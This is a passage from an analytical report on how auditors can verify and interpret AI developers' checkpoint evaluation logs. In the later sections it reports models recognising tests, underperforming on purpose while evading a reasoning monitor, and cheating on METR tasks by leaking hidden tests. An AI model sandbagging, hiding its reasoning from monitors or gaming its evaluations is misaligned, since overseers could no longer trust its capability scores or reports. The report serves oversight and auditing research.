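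Liu and Sharma also offer a website where developers can publish their records. The website can attest the inputs and outputs of an evaluation in the same way, but it does not check the scoring. The auditor would get the 200 transcripts of entry 129 with good evidence that they came from checkpoint 33, but she would have to rescore them herself.

### What an auditor can use now

Ansari's two surveys use the same four-point scale. "Deployable" means that a commercial product already provides the technical basis, "near-term" means two to three years, and "requires R&D" means five to ten years. The lowest rating is "speculative". Ansari assigned the ratings in *Beyond Training*. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 methods, agreed on five and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

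In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to design and put into use, assuming political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining technical problems in a year. They have low confidence in most of these estimates.

| Method | Rating | Date of rating |
|---|---|---|
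| Developer reports its own results, unsigned | Deployable | September 2026 |
| Inspection on site | Deployable | April 2026 |
| Repeating tests on the released model | Medium, under 1 year | November 2024 |
| Secure audit trail of changes to a model | Medium, 1–3 years | November 2024 |
| Same model confirmed by trusted hardware | Medium, 1–4 years | November 2024 |
| Model's answers attested by trusted hardware | Near-term | September 2026 |
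| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium, 1–6 years | November 2024 |
| Certificate for each answer | Requires R&D | September 2026 |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's answers | Requires R&D | September 2026 |
| Cryptographically signed evaluation results | Requires R&D | September 2026 |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D | April 2026 |

The ratings for trusted hardware cover different uses, though they seem to conflict. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* put it under "requires R&D" in April 2026, but that rating was for hardware strong enough for regulators to rely on, including for checks on whole training runs. The September rating is for a model that answers customers' questions. A developer testing its own checkpoints might be ready sooner than either date, because it controls the chips and doesn't have to change a product first.

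Proof of training kept its low rating partly because the April survey came out before *Training Witnesses*. The system in that paper makes proof of training more promising for models with a few billion weights, but so far there is little reason to raise the rating for the largest models.

For now, an auditor has to combine simpler methods. She can collect the hashes every night, choose which checkpoints the company keeps, watch a few tests and re-run others on the company's premises. Together these give her good evidence that the scores came from the files she holds.

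She can also gather some evidence that checkpoint 33 came from this training run by comparing its weights with those of other checkpoints, which takes an afternoon. Training changes the weights in small steps, so checkpoint 33 should be much closer to checkpoints 32 and 34 than to any separately trained model. The comparison would expose a substitute from another run, but not a copy of checkpoint 33 that someone had lightly retrained to hack less well.

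To catch that, she could ask the company to repeat a stretch of training while she watches, starting from checkpoint 32 with the saved data. Repeating all 10,000 steps would take 1.7% of the computation for the whole run, about eight times as much as the 52 re-runs, so she might settle for the first few hundred steps and compare the result with a snapshot saved at that point. Even an honest repeat may not match exactly, because calculations spread over thousands of chips can differ slightly in rounding. She and the company would have to agree beforehand on how large a difference to allow.

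## What the scores can and cannot show about capability

Even if checks confirm that the invented log has all 240 entries, that nobody has altered them, and that each score came from the checkpoint named beside it, the auditor still has to work out what the model could do at each point in training. A model that solves a hacking task without cheating has the skill, but if it fails, it may lack the skill, the company may have tested it badly, or the model may have failed on purpose.

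### What the whole series adds

An auditor can use a series of scores to date a change in ability only if the scores differ by more than chance would explain. In the five-checkpoint run described earlier, the hacking scores were 10, 14, 41, 44 and 23 percent. If each score came from 200 independent attempts, chance alone would typically separate neighbouring scores by three to five points. The rises from 10 to 14 and from 41 to 44 could easily be chance. The rise from 14 to 41 and the fall from 44 to 23 are much too large to be chance, so either the model or the test changed between those checkpoints.

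An auditor can date a change in capability from the scores only to within the gap between two tests. If the company stored every checkpoint but tested only every tenth, the auditor can test the checkpoint in the middle of the gap, then the one in the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Four tests are enough to place the change between two neighbouring checkpoints, provided the model kept the ability once it gained it.

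A series of scores also shows growth that is too slow to see between neighbouring checkpoints. Suppose the true success rate rises by one point per checkpoint. Two neighbouring scores differ by about 4.8 points through chance, which hides the rise. The slope of a straight line fitted through ten scores has a standard error of about 3.4/√82.5, or 0.37 points per checkpoint, so a slope of one point is clearly distinguishable from zero.

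Regulators will probably care most about how much notice the company had. If the invented run takes 12 weeks, the company saves a checkpoint about every 34 hours. If the hacking score rises by two points per checkpoint, a score of 30% leaves the company four checkpoints, or less than six days, before the alert level of 38%. A full evaluation under the EU Code should normally last at least 20 business days, and the score would rise by 40 points in that time. The company would have to pause training or get the result after the model has passed the alert level.

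The invented company did neither very convincingly. It let training continue after entry 129 and had about four days for the full evaluation it had ordered, so the auditor should ask how thorough that evaluation was. A sudden jump like the one from 14 to 41 percent comes without warning, and a company's only protection is the safety margin it set beforehand.

The auditor can also check whether the company tested later checkpoints less thoroughly than earlier ones. Suppose it cut the step limit from 300 to 100 after checkpoint 33 and the scores then stayed flat. The model's ability may have kept growing while the shorter limit held the scores down. She can measure the effect by rerunning checkpoint 33 with the 100-step limit. If its score drops from 36% to 29%, the later scores are probably about seven points too low.

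### Refusals can move a score either way

Companies can count a refused test question as a wrong answer, which understates the model's ability, or as a right answer, which overstates it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores under both methods for several biology tests. On 322 questions about solving problems in a virology laboratory, Astra scored 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with refusals counted as right.

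The second method can create the appearance of growth. Suppose a model can answer 40% of questions correctly, and that it refuses easy and hard questions equally often:

| Share of questions refused | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right | Score on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 46% | 40% |
| 30% | 28% | 58% | 40% |

As refusals rise from 10% to 30%, one score falls by eight points and the other rises by 12, although the model's ability hasn't changed. OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes very large jumps in some of the scores mostly to safety training. An auditor comparing checkpoints therefore needs the number of refusals at each one. The last column doesn't fully solve the problem, because a real model probably refuses the most dangerous questions, and those may also be the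 hardest.

### Low scores from weak tests

OpenAI tried several prompts and tool set-ups on Astra and still describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Better prompts, fine-tuning or longer attempts might bring out more. An automated test that an engineer started overnight is much more likely to understate capability than a release evaluation by a large team. The problem is greatest for lighter-touch evaluations, which the EU Code exempts from its rules on elicitation.

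Suppose that, before any test, an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a checkpoint has a dangerous skill. A full evaluation would detect the skill 90% of the time and a quick test 50% of the time, and each gives a false alarm in 1% of cases. The chance that the skill is there despite a low score is then:

- after the full evaluation, (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 2.5%
- after the quick test, (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 11%

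The low score on the quick test has only roughly halved her suspicion.

Four quick tests with low scores would bring the figure down to about 1.6% if their errors were independent, but the errors rarely are. If the harness lacks a tool that the model needs, the tool is missing from all four tests, and the fourth low score adds almost nothing to the first. A company could collect 60 low hacking scores this way and have little more evidence of safety than it had after one.

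### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell. They asked each model whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation (413 did) or from real use (333 did). The wording of the question mattered, so they used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best combination of up to five questions for each model from a list of 20.

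The reported scores are AUROCs, which measure how well a model separates test transcripts from real ones. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. At 0.89, a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 89% of the time. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. In each of the three companies' families of closed models, the newest model scored highest. Google's scores, for example, rose from 0.76 to 0.87.

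The transcripts of real use behind these figures came from public collections, which may differ from what any one company's customers do. Which model wrote a transcript also affected the answers, because every judging model rated transcripts by Claude models as more like real use. Most importantly, Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

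Other researchers check whether models say, unprompted, that they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Checkpoints are therefore hard to compare, because even if the first and last got identical tasks, the first usually treated them as real and the last usually didn't. Counting these remarks also underestimates how often models recognize tests. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but they didn't obviously behave as if they were unaware of them.

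Astra also often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, spent three days with a nearly final version of the model. Astra wrote that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its character.

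Apollo was testing conduct, and models recognising a test is a smaller problem when the test measures ability. A virology exam is easy to recognise as a test, but a model that recognises it may simply try its best, or may score higher by using its knowledge of the test to cheat. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour. When one group changed models' internal awareness of a test, their safety-related behaviour shifted, in different directions for different models. Another group added or removed written remarks about being tested and found at most small effects on the answers. For an auditor reading capability scores, recognition matters mainly because a model has to notice a test before it can deliberately underperform on it.

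### Underperforming on purpose

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether skilled people can detect sandbagging. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag. The team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead a second team, which had to find the sandbagging models.

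In the first round, the investigators had 160 working hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and classifying all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second round, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. An auditor with every transcript in the log is in roughly the same position as the investigators in the first round.

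The contest had only one team of investigators, and both sandbaggers used the same underlying model. The sandbaggers were also trained to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it. A model that decided on its own to underperform might reveal that decision in its written reasoning.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately score low without being detected. It told the model to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, each asked three times. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same drop. A monitoring model then read only the written reasoning for the questions each model had deliberately failed. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On 50 programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

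OpenAI also tested part of the monitoring system it uses in practice, which reads the whole transcript. On the multiple-choice questions it caught almost no deliberately wrong answers from either model, probably because they look like mistakes. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

Astra hid its sandbagging when instructed to, but not when OpenAI only mentioned that someone was monitoring its reasoning. Anthropic found no unprompted cases when it monitored Claude Opus 5 inside the company, and no explicit ones in an earlier search of Claude Opus 4.6. These searches were reasonable for models that tend to write down what they are doing, but they would be much less useful for a model with Astra's control over its reasoning.

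A series of scores can reveal sandbagging only if the model shows the ability before it starts to hide it. The model in the invented run scored 41 and 44 percent before it fell to 23, so the auditor has a drop to investigate. If it had hidden the ability as soon as it acquired it, the scores might have been 10, 14, 15, 15 and 16, and she would have seen slow, unremarkable progress.

*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that the tester may not know the model's true ability and so has nothing to compare a low score with. The paper's test compares two conditions. In one, the model answers data-analysis questions. In the other, it answers them after a note warns that models with more than ten right answers will go through a procedure that removes some of their abilities, and that this model already has ten right answers. A model that does worse with the note is probably holding back. An auditor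 could run the same comparison on a stored checkpoint, but it wouldn't catch a model that holds back in both conditions.

### Missing tests and worn-out tests

The logs don't record abilities that nobody tests for. For example, OpenAI tested Astra's control over its own reasoning by giving it a problem together with an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. The skill grew especially during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI could see because it had a test for it. The invented company tested for hacking, virology, chemistry and AI research, so its 240 entries would not have shown this growth.

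Evaluators also tend to write new tests after incidents. UK AISI wrote a new test for Astra after models had attacked real open-source projects, so older models' logs contain no scores on that test. An auditor can run a new test on old checkpoints if the company stored them, but the results would show what the models could do, not what the company knew at the time.

A test becomes less useful once its questions or solutions reach the training data, because a model can then remember answers it couldn't have worked out. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the skill was real. A perfect score also leaves no room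 for improvement, so no later checkpoint could have looked better than Astra on ExploitBench.

Engineers can inflate a test score without leaking the test. If they try five equally good prompts on the same 50 tasks and keep the highest score, a model with a true success rate of 40% will score about 48% on average. If they try one prompt in January and five in March, the logged score will rise by about eight points on average even if the model hasn't improved.

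Replacing a test that is no longer useful interrupts the series of scores. In Astra's evaluation, OpenAI retired two of its three tests of biological design and introduced three new ones. It reported results on the retired tests one last time, so readers can compare Astra with older models. A company that changes tests during a training run should likewise score at least one checkpoint on both the old and new versions and report both results.

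### Two or three false alarms in a normal log

Even a well-made test sometimes gives a high score by luck. Suppose each of the 240 entries has a 1% chance of crossing its alert level when the model doesn't have the dangerous ability, and that the entries are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.91

Such a log contains 2.4 false alarms on average and has a 22% chance of containing four or more. A few alarms are therefore normal even for a completely harmless model, and a log with none would be slightly unusual.

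How seriously to take an alarm depends on how many entries concern a model that really has the ability. If a test detects the ability 80% of the time, the expected numbers are:

| Entries where the ability is present | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 25% |
| 6 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 67% |
| 24 | 19.2 | 2.2 | 90% |

An alarm in the log does not prove that a model is dangerous, and a company that didn't act on one was not necessarily negligent. This matters most after an incident. Investigators who know that a model helped attack a hospital will search the log for warnings, and they will probably find one whether or not the company could have foreseen the attack. It is fairer to judge the company by how it treated all its alarms. If it investigated two and dismissed a third without reading a transcript, it should have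 to explain the difference.

Raising the alert level would reduce false alarms, but many more dangerous models would go undetected. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in 240 entries to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per entry. Suppose a harmless model solves 30% of the hacking tasks and a dangerous one 40%, with 200 attempts per test. An alert level of 37.5% gives a 1% false-alarm rate per entry and catches the dangerous model about 76% of the time. Reducing that rate to 0.02% requires an alert level of 41.4%, which catches the dangerous model only 34% of the time.

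It is better to keep the lower level and repeat any test that crosses it. The chance of two independent false alarms in a row is one in 10,000, while a test that detects the ability 80% of the time would detect it twice in a row 64% of the time. The company has to fix the rule in advance and keep both scores. Repeating the test only filters out false alarms caused by chance. If a fault in the scoring program caused the first alarm, it will probably cause the second, and it could also produce a string of alarms at neighbouring checkpoints. Someone has to read the transcripts to find the fault.

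### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The result of METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR classified certain transcripts (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

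GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR tried three ways of counting such attempts:

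| Attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range its tasks can measure. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. METR still judged that the model was not significantly ahead of others in software and research, but it relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

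The three ways of counting suit different purposes. Someone using the model as a programmer would want to know what it can do within the rules. The 11.3-hour figure is the closest of the three to that, though it may be too low, because the model might have solved some tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated on them. A regulator worried about cyberattacks should be more interested in the cheating itself, because it takes some hacking skill.

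In entry 129, the score is 36% if the six disputed successes count as failures, 37.1% (72 of 194) if the auditor leaves them out, and 39% if they count as successes. Only the last crosses the alert level of 38%. Someone with only the scores would have had one of these numbers and would have needed the transcripts to recount under a different rule.

METR could count only the cheating it detected. It had access to the model's full written reasoning, which makes cheating easier to spot. A model that hid its reasoning better would have appeared more honest and more capable. METR says it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Likewise, a falling rate of cheating across checkpoints could mean that training made the model more honest or that it made the model better at hiding its cheating.

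### What outsiders can repair

Rescoring is the easiest correction because it needs only the transcripts. An auditor can read the 78 attempts that entry 129 originally counted as successes in about 13 hours, at ten minutes each, checking for cheating and marking errors. A sample of the failures should reveal refusals and missing tools. If she chooses her counting rule before seeing the new score, she avoids picking the rule that gives the result she expected.

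An auditor needs a stored checkpoint, or a company willing to do the work for her, to find out whether the model could have done better. Fine-tuning is the most promising method. In the sandbagging contest, training a model on a single correct example of a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a few correct answers as the most widely used approach. Some newer techniques change a model's internal signals directly instead. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that its techniques need access to the weights, and anyone with that access can already use fine-tuning.

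Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some honest models, so it could not reliably show which models had been sandbagging. This is a smaller problem for a regulator, because a thief who stole the weights could fine-tune the model too. If checkpoint 33 solves 36% of the hacking tasks, and 50% after a little training, the thief could also reach 50%. The company should plan its safeguards around the higher figure, whether or not the model had been sandbagging.

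Training on correct examples from one test did not remove sandbagging on another, so the auditor needs correct examples of the specific task she is worried about. Taylor and colleagues took theirs from a stronger model, but a developer testing the strongest model in the world has no stronger model to use. Experts would have to write the examples, which they couldn't do for an ability that no person has. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their artificial sandbaggers may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms without being deliberately trained to.

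The auditor can replace overused tests with new tasks, keep them secret and run them once. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own measures instead of only checking the company's, and that they protect the criteria from gaming. New tasks can also cover abilities the company never tested, but only those the auditor thinks to include. If the company has deleted a checkpoint, the auditor can only rescore its old transcripts.

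The hardest gap to close is between a score and real harm. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluation science is so young that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to check, even when outsiders can be sure they have tested the right model securely. In OpenAI's biology tests, for example, Astra exceeded the company's thresholds on three of the four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. On the fourth it scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct, against a threshold of 54%. OpenAI cautiously treated the model as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

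The tests OpenAI ran on Astra don't establish that the model's answers would help a novice in the laboratory. OpenAI chose the tests because it suspects that practical laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack, and it took the 31% threshold for the virology questions from the scores of 36 experts who answered the same questions. Measuring the help a novice would get requires giving novices the model and a laboratory and seeing what they achieve. OpenAI has run such studies on earlier models and says that further ones may change its conclusion about Astra.
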